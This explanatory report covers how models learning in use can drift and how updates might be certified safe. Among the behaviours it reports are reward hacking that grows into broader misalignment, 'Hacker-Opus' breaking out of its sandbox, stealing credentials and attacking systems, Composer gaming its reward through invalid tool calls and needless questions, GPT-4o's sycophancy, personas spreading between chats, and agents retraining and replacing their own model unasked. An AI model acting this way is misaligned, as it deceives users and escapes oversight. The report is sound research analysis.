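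Wang and colleagues' misalignment score came from 44 questions, few of which resembled the training data. Dubiński and colleagues retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. They then asked it questions similar to Wang's, but told it to format its answers as Python strings, as if it were writing code. Its misalignment was near zero on ordinary questions but 0.41% (about one answer in 240) with the Python format. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

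Mixing good and bad data from the start hid the problem more thoroughly. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were good conversations, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's ordinary answers were misaligned, compared with 22.3% in the Python format. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment because it appears only when a prompt resembles the harmful part of the training data. They also found it in GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. When they presented test questions as class material, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, so this control was less free of misalignment than it first seemed.

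A model's internal features might reveal misalignment that standard questions miss. In OpenAI's experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Dubiński and colleagues found conditional misalignment at the same 5%, so the feature may have been an early sign of behaviour that the standard questions did not bring out.

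### Learning to cheat

Developers can screen training data for bad answers, but in reinforcement learning a model may discover bad behaviour by itself. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the intended task, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether reward hacking leads to wider misalignment. They gave a model information about possible hacks, in its prompt or through synthetic documents, and trained it on coding tasks where those hacks worked, taken from Anthropic's real training process. The model learned to cheat on these tasks and then misbehaved in unrelated tests.

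The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that a model produced a weakened version of a tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in chat, but it remained misaligned when programming.

Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly, since Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, tried it on open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In most runs the model learned to cheat, but the misalignment that followed was inconsistent. One of the worst models, a version of Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights, had an overall misalignment score of 12.8%, mostly because it failed a test of whether it would frame a colleague 65% of the time. The overall score appears to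 be a plain average of six tests, and without that one it would be 2.4%. In two of the four models, the synthetic documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not found.

In a later and much more serious case, Anthropic researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew to be hackable (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*). In simulated security tests, the resulting model, "Hacker-Opus", broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model had never launched an unauthorised attack.

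Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader, much as Dubiński and colleagues' models did on ordinary questions. The Hacker-Opus researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sought rewards beyond the current task. They tentatively conclude that reward hacking may have contributed to recent cyberattacks by AI agents. In its assessment of such incidents, Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not indicate misalignment this severe, and that it has since added tests for it.

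### Giving the model permission

Blocking every possible hack is difficult, so Anthropic tried telling the model during training that hacking was allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting. If the instructions allow cheating, training is less likely to strengthen a dishonest character. Strict instructions against hacking seem to have the opposite effect. The Decoder reports that they made models more likely to sabotage and lie.

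The prompts can be very simple. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* reports that one of the technique's inventors was surprised that adding "You are a malicious evil assistant" was enough to reduce misalignment significantly. The developer leaves this sentence out when the model is deployed.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that inoculated models still learn the unwanted behaviour. Models inoculated while training on insecure code behaved well by default, but prompts such as "You are evil" easily brought out misalignment, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree.

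Dubiński and colleagues found that even innocent prompts could do this, including one that described the model as "maximally truth-seeking". They also trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that leads models to adopt Hitler's identity. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler in 31% of tests. With inoculation, it almost never did so by default, but nearly always did when the inoculation prompt was present.

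Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers, rather than another model's, made the inoculation prompt less likely to trigger misalignment later, but did not eliminate the effect. In an experiment on deliberately wrong trivia answers, the prompt triggered misalignment in about 12% of answers when the model had trained on its own text, and about 22% when it had trained on another model's. Training on its own answers did not reliably help Qwen3-32B.

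Conditional misalignment could be especially troublesome for a model that keeps learning during deployment. A coding agent that picked up bad habits from its work would every day encounter inputs that trigger the misalignment, because its work is also its training data. Its answers to general questions might still look fine.

### When only the notes change

An agent can also drift while its weights stay fixed, if it saves notes about what worked and reads them before later tasks. Suppose an agent that sells the strawberry speaker records that customers buy more often when it leaves out the limits of the warranty. The note may be accurate, and it doesn't mention deception. But hundreds of notes like it could gradually make the agent less honest. This kind of decline is sometimes called misevolution.

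In one of Hacker-Opus's simulations, such notes recorded that an earlier agent had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but had stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus attacked the site anyway, so the earlier agent's restraint did not carry over. The notes may not have encouraged the attack, though, since the model also attacked in simulations without them.

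A person or a monitoring program can delete a harmful note, but must first recognise that it is harmful. The warranty note looks like ordinary sales experience unless the reader knows how the agent will use it.

### Learning that nobody curated

The LessWrong post describes three routes by which learning in use could change a model's goals and values. In the best supported, developers would lose control over how the model generalises. Before release they can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour, but a model that learns in use is in effect training to do well at whatever job it has. The post compares this to people who may become less honest about how they spend their time when their employers reward billable hours.

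The experiments on emergent misalignment and reward hacking support the central claim that narrow training can change behaviour broadly. Most used data or tasks that researchers chose because they were harmful, so they don't show how often learning from a typical user's work would have this effect. Wang and colleagues' mixtures of good and bad data give a rough idea of how much bad data it takes. Misalignment appeared in ordinary tests when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code it appeared only when 75% was insecure.

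One proposed safeguard is character training, which aims to give a model stable traits. A developer could repeat a little of it each day before the updated model goes back into use. The quick recovery after 120 good examples suggests that a small amount could be enough. But character training that consists mainly of conversations may correct how the model behaves in conversation but not how it behaves on tasks, as happened with human feedback in Anthropic's 2025 experiment, so the daily examples would have to resemble the tasks the model does in use.

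Developers could also limit how far updates can move a model from the version they tested, or store what it learns as text. According to the post, the risks are much more severe when updates have no limit and nobody can read them. Another option is to withhold an update until a monitor approves the output the model would learn from. This would prevent the model from learning from cheating unless the monitor missed it.

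### Reflection that reorganises values

The second route is value systematisation, the researcher Richard Ngo's term for coming to treat one's earlier values as special cases of something simpler and broader. Utilitarians, for example, may start from ordinary moral intuitions and conclude that total welfare is what matters. This can lead to admirable views, such as concern for animals, but an extreme version could justify killing everyone to end suffering.

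The LessWrong post argues that a capable agent will have reasons to reflect on its goals. Its instructions to be helpful and harmless sometimes conflict, so it has to decide which matters more. It may also face situations its developers didn't anticipate, where human preferences are unclear. Some developers encourage reflection, and Anthropic writes in its constitution for Claude that it hopes Claude will endorse its values after careful thought. A model that learns in use could store its conclusions and act on them later.

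The idea that a model could change its values by reflecting on them rests on argument and comparisons with people. The experiments above did not test this, because they changed models by training them on examples or rewards. According to the post, other researchers disagree about whether reflection would have this effect. An agent might reflect only on how to reach its goals, and good character training might give it values that survive reflection. If the agent has to reason and store its conclusions in plain language, a monitor could notice a worrying change before the agent acts on it.

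### Values that spread through shared memory

Several copies of a model may read and write the same memory, as Claude Code agents already do when they share a file of project instructions. A value that one copy writes down can then influence the others. The post summarises Alex Mallen's argument that some values would spread more than others. If only one copy in a thousand leaves messages to shape future copies, every message about values in the shared memory will come from that copy. Mallen argues that most values that involve this kind of long-term ambition are dangerous.

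The evidence so far is observational. Adele Lopez has described "spiral personas", characters that chatbots adopt in some conversations. Chatbots in these personas persuade users to bring the characters back in other chats and to post prompts online that recreate them. Because people carried the text between conversations, these cases show that a persona can spread, but not how fast it would spread through a memory that agents share directly.

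Storing memories as text lets people read them, but it is a weaker safeguard here because an agent can also copy them. If files hold an agent's whole personality, copying them is enough to recreate the agent elsewhere, whereas an agent that had learned through its weights would need to copy the entire network. The post still describes shared memories that nobody can read as the greater concern.

### Learning as correction

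Learning in use could also make a model safer. When a frozen model misbehaves in a new situation, the developer's usual quick fix is to add a sentence to its system prompt. A model that can learn lasting lessons could be retrained on the mistake within days, and the LessWrong post suggests this might be more robust. An agent that remembers its past actions could also better explain why it took them, if it is honest.

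Emergent misalignment was easy to reverse, which is encouraging, but the researchers who reversed it already knew what they were trying to correct. Developers can retrain a model only on mistakes that someone has noticed, and conditional misalignment is easy to miss. According to the post, a method that lets a model keep learning new skills may also not work as well for teaching it better behaviour.

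## What happened when deployed systems learned from their users?

A few companies have trained deployed models on how their users responded. Most of what outsiders know about the results comes from company posts and news reports. These are weaker evidence than controlled experiments on fine-tuning, but they concern real users, who do things researchers don't plan for.

### Tay may not have learned much

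In March 2016, Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. It imitated a young American woman, and its website claimed that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within hours, Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, including Holocaust denial. Microsoft took it offline within a day.

Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called Tay an experiment in "real-time machine learning", but some of its output required no learning. If a user tweeted "repeat after me", Tay posted whatever came next, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016).

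eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Microsoft's chatbot Tay began by parroting users and ended up generating offensive tweets of its own. Tay may have updated its weights on users' messages, saved their phrases and reused them, or responded only to the text of each conversation, as a frozen model does. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay, which is consistent with any of these explanations.

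If Tay did learn, it learned directly from users' messages, within a few hours at most. Peter Lee, a vice-president at Microsoft Research, said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. Engineers later stopped Tay from making racist and sexist remarks, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter. When Microsoft accidentally released it again during testing on 30 March, it tweeted about drugs instead, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

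Microsoft's Tay is good evidence that strangers will attack a chatbot that accepts their input. Nobody outside the company knows whether Tay's weights changed, so we can learn little about continual learning from it.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is much better documented. GPT-4o was a model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as seeking people's approval, often through flattery or agreement, instead of improving the answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

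OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, using a weighted combination of reward signals. Some of these signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

A small example shows how this could favour flattery. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the total rewards are

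frank: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w.

The frank reply scores higher overall when w is below one third. Above that, training makes flattery more common, even though the main signal still favours the frank reply.

OpenAI has not published the actual reward weights, but its explanation is similar. It believes the update weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Other changes, including those to memory and data freshness, may have contributed. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In the example, two changes that each moved a fifth of the weight to approval would be harmless alone, but together they would raise w to 0.4 and flattery would earn the higher reward.

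Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability, behaviour and safety, had experts try the model by hand, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of people. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to trust the positive results over the experts' impressions.

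The A/B test was a weak safeguard against flattery because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had partly trained the model to improve. A model that had learned to flatter people would likely do well on the test.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it could tell from early use that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday, it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because it had kept the old weights, but it couldn't take back advice people had already received.

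OpenAI has not said how old the ratings in the training data were. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, so users' ratings probably took weeks or months to affect the model. Because that left plenty of time for testing, OpenAI's main changes afterwards were to its tests and release decisions. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, and give more weight to experts' impressions even when the quantitative results are good.

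### Cursor's suggestions

Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next change and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model behind Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor trains the model on which suggestions people accept.

In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

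0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model should therefore make a suggestion only when the programmer has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The average reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether it leads to more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

GitHub Copilot, a competitor of Cursor, used a separate filter in 2022. The filter scored each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor preferred to change the model itself, because the model already had a detailed representation of the code.

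The training uses a result called the policy gradient theorem:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)].

Here θ is the model's weights, s is the state of the code, a is the model's action, π is the probability that the model takes that action, and R is the reward. J is the average reward, and ∇ gives the direction in which changing the weights raises a quantity fastest. In effect, training makes actions that earned a positive reward more probable and those that earned a negative one less probable.

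The average on the right has to be calculated from data on the current version of the model. After an update, the existing data describe how programmers responded to the previous version, so Cursor releases the new one and collects data again. Each cycle took one and a half to two hours in September 2025.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement came almost entirely from removing suggestions they would have rejected. If the old acceptance rate had been 25%, for example, rejections would have fallen from 75 to about 54 for every 100 suggestions the old model made.

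### Training a coding agent every five hours

In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described a similar method for Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding tasks. Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code while a programmer supervises. Developers usually train such models in simulated projects. The researchers argue that the person giving the instructions is the hardest thing to simulate, so they train Composer with real users.

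A cycle takes about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current version and converts them into rewards.
2. It adjusts all of the model's weights.
3. It runs automated tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant losses of ability.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

Each version is still frozen while in use, but it may be only hours old. Cursor could release more than 30 versions in a week. The rewards are noisy, and the researchers say they need large batches of data to make progress.

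A/B tests of Composer 1.5 showed small improvements. The share of its edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These results all come from Cursor, which sells the product and gave no margins of error.

Jackson and colleagues also report two cases of reward hacking. In the first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so these calls had no effect on training. Making one was similar to abstaining on a test where abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses points. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

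In the other case, Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Asking is useful when an instruction is unclear, but nothing in the reward limited how often Composer asked. The share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not changed the reward, which it did after noticing the decline while monitoring the model. Cursor's account does not mention restoring an earlier version of the model in either case.

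The researchers accept that training on live use creates more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that the hacking is easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real programmers notice when their work isn't getting done. The researchers therefore see each attempt as revealing a problem to fix.

This is reasonable for broken requests, which an annoyed programmer will quickly notice, but less convincing for faults that users like or can't detect. GPT-4o's users were also real, and their approval helped cause the problem. A programmer might also keep code with a hidden security flaw, and the flaw would then look like a success. Training on insecure code is a known cause of emergent misalignment.

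Cursor expects feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks. Programmers currently respond within about an hour of an edit, but may soon return only every few hours to judge a finished piece of work. Each judgement should then be clearer, since it concerns the whole result, but the delay between a mistake and its correction would grow. Cursor is also exploring versions for particular organisations, though a small organisation might struggle to supply the large batches this training needs.

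### Learning from machines at Bosch

Factories are a narrower case, because the data come from machines rather than people's opinions. In *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) tested a method called ReCL for predictive maintenance at Bosch, a German engineering company. Predictive maintenance aims to identify equipment that needs attention before it fails.

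Rehearsal would help such a model keep what it learned earlier, but factories often can't store their old data, because there is too much of it or their rules or systems don't allow it. ReCL instead reconstructs approximate examples from the model's weights. It relies on the fact that training tends to settle on weights that leave the widest possible margin between categories. In the simplest case, a classifier that separates two categories with a straight line, those weights are a weighted sum of the training examples closest to the line. A program can therefore search for examples that would have produced the weights, and mix them with the new data.

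The researchers report large improvements on standard image datasets, a public industrial dataset and data from Bosch. One Bosch test used recorded data from a high-volume machining process, and another used streaming machine data. These test whether a model can learn from a sequence of real factory data without forgetting, but they were not live trials in which Bosch used the model's predictions to decide when to repair its machines.

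With ReCL's approach, deleting a factory's records may not keep them confidential, because a program could still reconstruct them from the model's weights.

### How a model shapes its own training data

When a company trains a model on users' responses, the model's behaviour helps determine the next round of data. This feedback loop can turn a slight preference into a large change. A network that learns from trail camera photographs has no such loop, because it does not affect which animals walk past.

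Suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies are flattering and the rest are frank, and users approve of 60% of the flattering replies and 50% of the frank ones. If each update scales each style's frequency in proportion to its approval rate, the ratio of flattering to frank replies grows by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 per update. The table shows how long the shift toward flattery would take at Composer's pace and at GPT-4o's pace of about five updates a year.

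| Updates | Flattering replies | Time at one update every five hours | Time at five updates a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | – | – |
| 5 | 22% | 25 hours | 1 year |
| 10 | 41% | 50 hours | 2 years |
| 20 | 81% | 100 hours | 4 years |

The times are only illustrative, because one OpenAI update involves far more training than one Cursor update. But faster updates leave less time to notice a gradual change, and a test that compares each version only with the previous one could miss it, since each update in the example makes a change of less than five percentage points.

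The users can change as well. People who enjoy flattery may use the chatbot more and rate it more often, while those who dislike it may leave. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Learning from users can also leave gaps in the feedback. If Tab stops making suggestions in some kind of file, Cursor no longer learns whether programmers would have accepted them, so the model could keep suggesting nothing even after its suggestions would have become useful. Policy gradient methods reduce this problem by having the model choose partly at random, so it occasionally tries something it would normally avoid.

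Predictive maintenance would have a similar problem in live use. If a model warns that a part is about to fail and an engineer replaces the part, the failure never happens. The new data then contain a warning without a failure, which looks like a false alarm. A model trained on these data could learn to stop giving correct warnings.

Companies can at least study a learning loop that they set up themselves. But *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the security company Irregular in September 2026, describes controlled experiments in which coding agents given a routine maintenance task sometimes retrained and replaced the model they ran on, without any instruction to do so.

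A check on a feedback loop is most useful when it measures something that the reward does not. Cursor noticed Composer's excessive questions because it tracked how often the model made edits. Its A/B tests may be less independent because they measure lasting edits and dissatisfied replies, the kind of user response that Cursor also turns into rewards. A security review of a random sample of the code that programmers kept would be a stronger check because it could find flaws they missed.

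## Can an update be proved safe before it is applied?

OpenAI and Cursor tested each new version of their models after training it. A model that updated itself every few hours, or separately for each customer, would need those tests after every update. Some researchers are trying to prove in advance that no update of a certain kind can break a requirement, such as 90% accuracy on an earlier task.

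Good test scores before an update cannot rule out failures after it. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained language models that passed standard tests of safety, honesty and privacy. After a single training step on harmless Alpaca data, the models answered harmful questions, lied and leaked information they were supposed to have forgotten. The researchers had trained them to fail in this way, so the result does not show how often ordinary models would.

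### A region of safe weights

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, define what a proof would have to establish. Let θ be the model's current weights. An update mechanism M is any procedure that takes those weights and a new dataset D′ and proposes a change. Let φ measure how badly the model does on an example, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The mechanism is δ-safe if

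E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ for every dataset D′,

where E is the average over examples (x, y) of the old task. With δ = 0.1, the updated model must get at least 90% of the old task right whatever it trains on, even if an attacker chose the data.

The definition does not require the model to learn anything, so a mechanism that never changes the weights is δ-safe if the original model meets the requirement. The difficulty is allowing useful changes while remaining δ-safe.

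Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues prove updates safe in advance by finding a locally invariant domain, a connected region of weight settings that includes the current weights. Every setting in the region meets the safety requirement. Any training method can then propose new weights. If they fall outside the region, the system replaces them with the nearest setting inside it, a step called projection.

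Take a network with two weights, whose score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ must stay positive on the inputs (2, 1) and (1, −0.5). The current weights are (1, 1), which give scores of 3 and 0.5. Suppose each weight may move by up to r in either direction. On (2, 1), the lowest possible score comes from the smallest values of both weights:

2(1 − r) + (1 − r) = 3 − 3r.

On (1, −0.5), the second weight multiplies a negative number, so the lowest score combines the smallest first weight with the largest second weight:

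(1 − r) − 0.5(1 + r) = 0.5 − 1.5r.

Both scores stay positive if r is below 1/3. With r = 0.3, the safe region is a box in which each weight lies between 0.7 and 1.3. An update to weights of (0.4, 1.5) would make the second score −0.35. The system instead clamps each weight to the nearest allowed value, which gives (0.7, 1.3) and a second score of 0.05.

The box also rules out some harmless updates. Weights of (2, 1) would give scores of 5 and 1.5, but the system would still reduce the first weight to 1.3.

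### Bounding every network in the box

A real network has many layers, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use interval bound propagation. This method works through the network layer by layer and calculates a lowest and a highest value for each unit. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) gives the usual formula, for a layer with fixed weights and an input that varies between x_low and x_high:

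lowest output = W⁺x_low + W⁻x_high + b,

where W⁺ contains the positive weights, W⁻ the negative ones, and b the biases. To certify an update, the researchers keep the input fixed and let the weights vary, as in the two-weight example. From the second layer on, the incoming activity varies as well, and the bounds have to allow for both.

A ReLU unit's output never falls when its input rises, so the method applies the function to the lower and upper bounds separately. GELU's output falls slightly as its input rises through some negative values, so it needs an adjusted rule.

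At the last layer, the method compares the lowest possible logit for the right class with the highest possible logit for every other class. If the right class's logit is higher in every comparison, every network in the box classifies that example correctly. The accuracy of each network in the box is therefore at least the share of examples that pass this test. The calculation takes at most about four times as long as running the network once.

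These bounds are reliable but often much too wide, because the method ignores how units vary together. For example, a layer might turn two numbers, a and b, into 0.6a + 0.8b and −0.8a + 0.6b. This rotates the point (a, b) around the origin without changing its distance from it. If a and b can each vary by 1 in either direction, the bound on each output's variation is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. After ten such layers the bound is 1.4¹⁰, or about 29, although the true outputs can never vary by more than about 1.4.

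The bounds widen most for changes to the early layers, because those changes pass through every later layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore expect the boxes for deep networks to keep the early layers almost frozen and leave most of the room for learning in the last few layers.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that ReLU units add to the problem when their input could be positive or negative. Tighter methods take more computation.

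### The largest box may not be the most useful

The researchers' algorithm finds a box by increasing its size and applying a penalty if the worst-case performance inside it breaks the requirement. Accuracy is hard to optimise because it changes in jumps, so the search uses the probability the network assigns to the correct class instead. The final certificate uses accuracy.

Searching for the largest box tends to widen the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output. Boxes from early in the search worked better for learning the next task than the largest ones did. The researchers therefore save several boxes during the search and choose among them when an update arrives.

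Knowing something about the next task helps much more. In one test, a network learned to recognise two handwritten digits and then two others, with updates restricted to an ordinary box. It got only 20% of the second pair right, which is worse than guessing among the four digits. The researchers then used a small sample of the second task to estimate which 82.5% of the weights mattered least to it, and froze those. Average accuracy rose to 73%, though it varied widely between runs. Without the sample, the best result from freezing weights was 39%.

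The guarantee about the old task holds for any new data. But how well the model learns may depend on whether its developer can predict what it will need to learn.

A sequence of tasks narrows the allowed range of weights further, because the weights have to stay inside the box for every earlier task. If one task allows a weight between 0.7 and 1.3 and the next allows 1.1 to 1.9, only the range from 1.1 to 1.3 remains. A developer who kept some of the old examples, as in rehearsal, can compute a new box around the current weights that covers all the old tasks together.

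### From a sample to a guarantee

The definition of a safe update concerns every example the old task could produce, but researchers have only a sample of N examples. If the examples are independent draws from the task, the error rate in the sample is unlikely to be far below the true one. Hoeffding's inequality gives the necessary safety margin for a measure that lies between 0 and 1:

√(log(1/β) / (2N)),

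where β is the accepted probability that the sample is misleading. With N = 10,000 and β = 0.01, the margin is about 1.5 percentage points. To certify an error rate of at most 10%, the worst-case rate in the sample must therefore be no more than 8.5%. With only 100 examples the margin is 15 points, so even a perfect result would not be enough.

The sample must also be independent of the choice of box. If an algorithm adjusts a box until it does well on certain examples, the box's result on those examples will be partly luck. For instance, if the algorithm tries 1,000 boxes that all fail the true requirement, and each has a 1% chance of passing on the sample, about ten will pass.

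The simplest remedy is to choose the box using one sample and certify it using another. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues require examples held out from training, but their pseudocode trains the model and computes its box on the same dataset. A developer who followed it literally would need a fresh sample for the certificate. The developer could test ten saved boxes on that sample by dividing β by ten, which would raise the margin only from 1.5 to 1.9 points.

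### What the experiments certified

The main test of the method was Split-MNIST, which divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. The network had two convolutional layers and a final layer, and all three could change. In the easiest version, the network received the task number along with the image, and it retained what it had learned under all the continual learning methods.

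In the hardest version, the network has to choose among all the digits it has learned so far. Accuracy fell as tasks accumulated, but the certified method remained competitive with methods that offer no guarantee, such as elastic weight consolidation. With 15,000 stored examples, it did better than A-GEM, which also uses old examples. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to compute the box, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

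Split-CIFAR10 uses small photographs of animals and vehicles. The researchers trained all of a larger network, ResNet18, on the first task and then updated only its last layer. When every task was to tell animals from other things, the certified method was consistently more accurate than the alternatives. Its guaranteed minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy the alternatives achieved, as expected, because the guarantee has to hold for the worst network in the box.

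The experiments with language models also changed only a small part of the system. Five models, including ones from OpenAI and Alibaba, converted online comments into lists of numbers, and a single layer on top used these lists to classify the comments as hate speech or not. The researchers trained this layer on one dataset, computed a box for it and then trained it on five other datasets, including one of Twitter posts. In a similar experiment, they trained a classifier to label reviews as positive, neutral or negative, first in English and then in other languages.

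In both experiments, the certificates guaranteed useful accuracy on the original data, though the updates sometimes lost a little accuracy on the new data. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call this the first evidence that such guarantees can work in practical systems based on language models. But interval bounds are tightest for a single layer, because additional layers widen them, and the experiments never changed the language models' own weights. The results are therefore weak evidence that anyone could certify updates to a whole chatbot.

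### Protecting only the weights behind refusals

A developer who cannot certify a whole language model might try to protect only the weights that matter for refusing dangerous requests. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, examined four methods for finding these weights. They ran each method on ten sets of harmful requests to check whether it identified the same part of the network every time.

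They could not reproduce the method that looks for whole layers. For the other three, they divided the number of components that appeared on all ten lists by the number that appeared on at least one. This ratio was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72, but it fell when they removed components that also mattered for harmless requests, for example from 0.62 to 0.16 for one method on Llama 2 7B. They conclude that current methods do not reliably find a stable region.

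This measure is strict. If each of the ten lists independently missed just 5% of the same region, the overlap would be only 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The results are therefore compatible with a shared core of important weights, but a developer who froze the weights on one list would probably leave other important weights free to change.

Even a complete list might not help a developer who steers only the start of an update away from those weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that fine-tuning that starts in a harmless direction can curve into directions that damage safety. Projection after every step avoids this problem by keeping the weights inside the box, but someone must still have certified that box for refusals.

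### Certifying what an agent will do

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. Its agents move around small grids, such as a frozen lake with holes in the ice. An agent learns one map, then trains on another with the holes in different places. The aim is to prove that the agent would still avoid the holes on the first map.

The method needs a rule that labels each action in each position as safe or unsafe, for example "if there is a hole to the left, moving left is unsafe". A program uses the rule to list every position with at least one unsafe action. The agent passes if its most probable action is safe in all of these positions.

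The most probable action can change suddenly, so the search for a box uses the total probability of the safe actions instead. If a position has m safe actions, their total probability must exceed m/(m + 1). At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/(m + 1), and the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most probable action is safe.

A high total probability for the safe actions does not guarantee a safe choice if it is below the threshold. Suppose two actions are safe and one is unsafe, so the threshold is 2/3. If the safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and the unsafe one has 0.40, the agent chooses a safe action. If these change to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the safe total rises from 0.60 to 0.61, but the agent now chooses the unsafe action.

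Because the check covers every dangerous position, this certificate needs no sampling margin. It holds wherever the agent starts on the first map and whatever route it takes. Anisimov and colleagues trained ten agents with each method on a four-by-four lake:

| Training on the second map | First map: no fall | First map: reached goal | Second map: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 10% | 0% | 100% |
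| Elastic weight consolidation | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 90% | 100% |

SafeAdapt guarantees that the agent avoids the holes but not that it reaches the goal, so the middle figure can be below 100%. On larger lakes, the agents stayed safe on the first map but did slightly worse on the second.

In another game, agents collected apples and had to avoid poisoned ones. After training on a new layout, agents trained with the other two methods would have made an unsafe move in an average of 7% of the dangerous positions on the old layout. None of them collected a poisoned apple there, because their routes avoided those positions. Only the SafeAdapt agents would have moved safely in all the dangerous positions.

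The proof requires a finite list of positions, at least one safe action in each, and an original agent that passes the test. The agent must also always take its most probable action. A small grid meets these conditions easily, but nobody can list every situation a car might encounter or every conversation a chatbot might have. The certificate covers only the holes on the first map, so the agent could still fall into a new one.

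### Recovering the released model exactly

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026, preprint) also restricts each weight to an interval, but offers a different guarantee. Its method applies to models whose developers have compressed each weight to 4 bits. Each 4-bit weight is one of 16 values multiplied by a scale it shares with nearby weights, so each stored value stands for a range of possible values. For example, if the available values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, a stored 0.3 stands for anything between 0.25 and 0.35.

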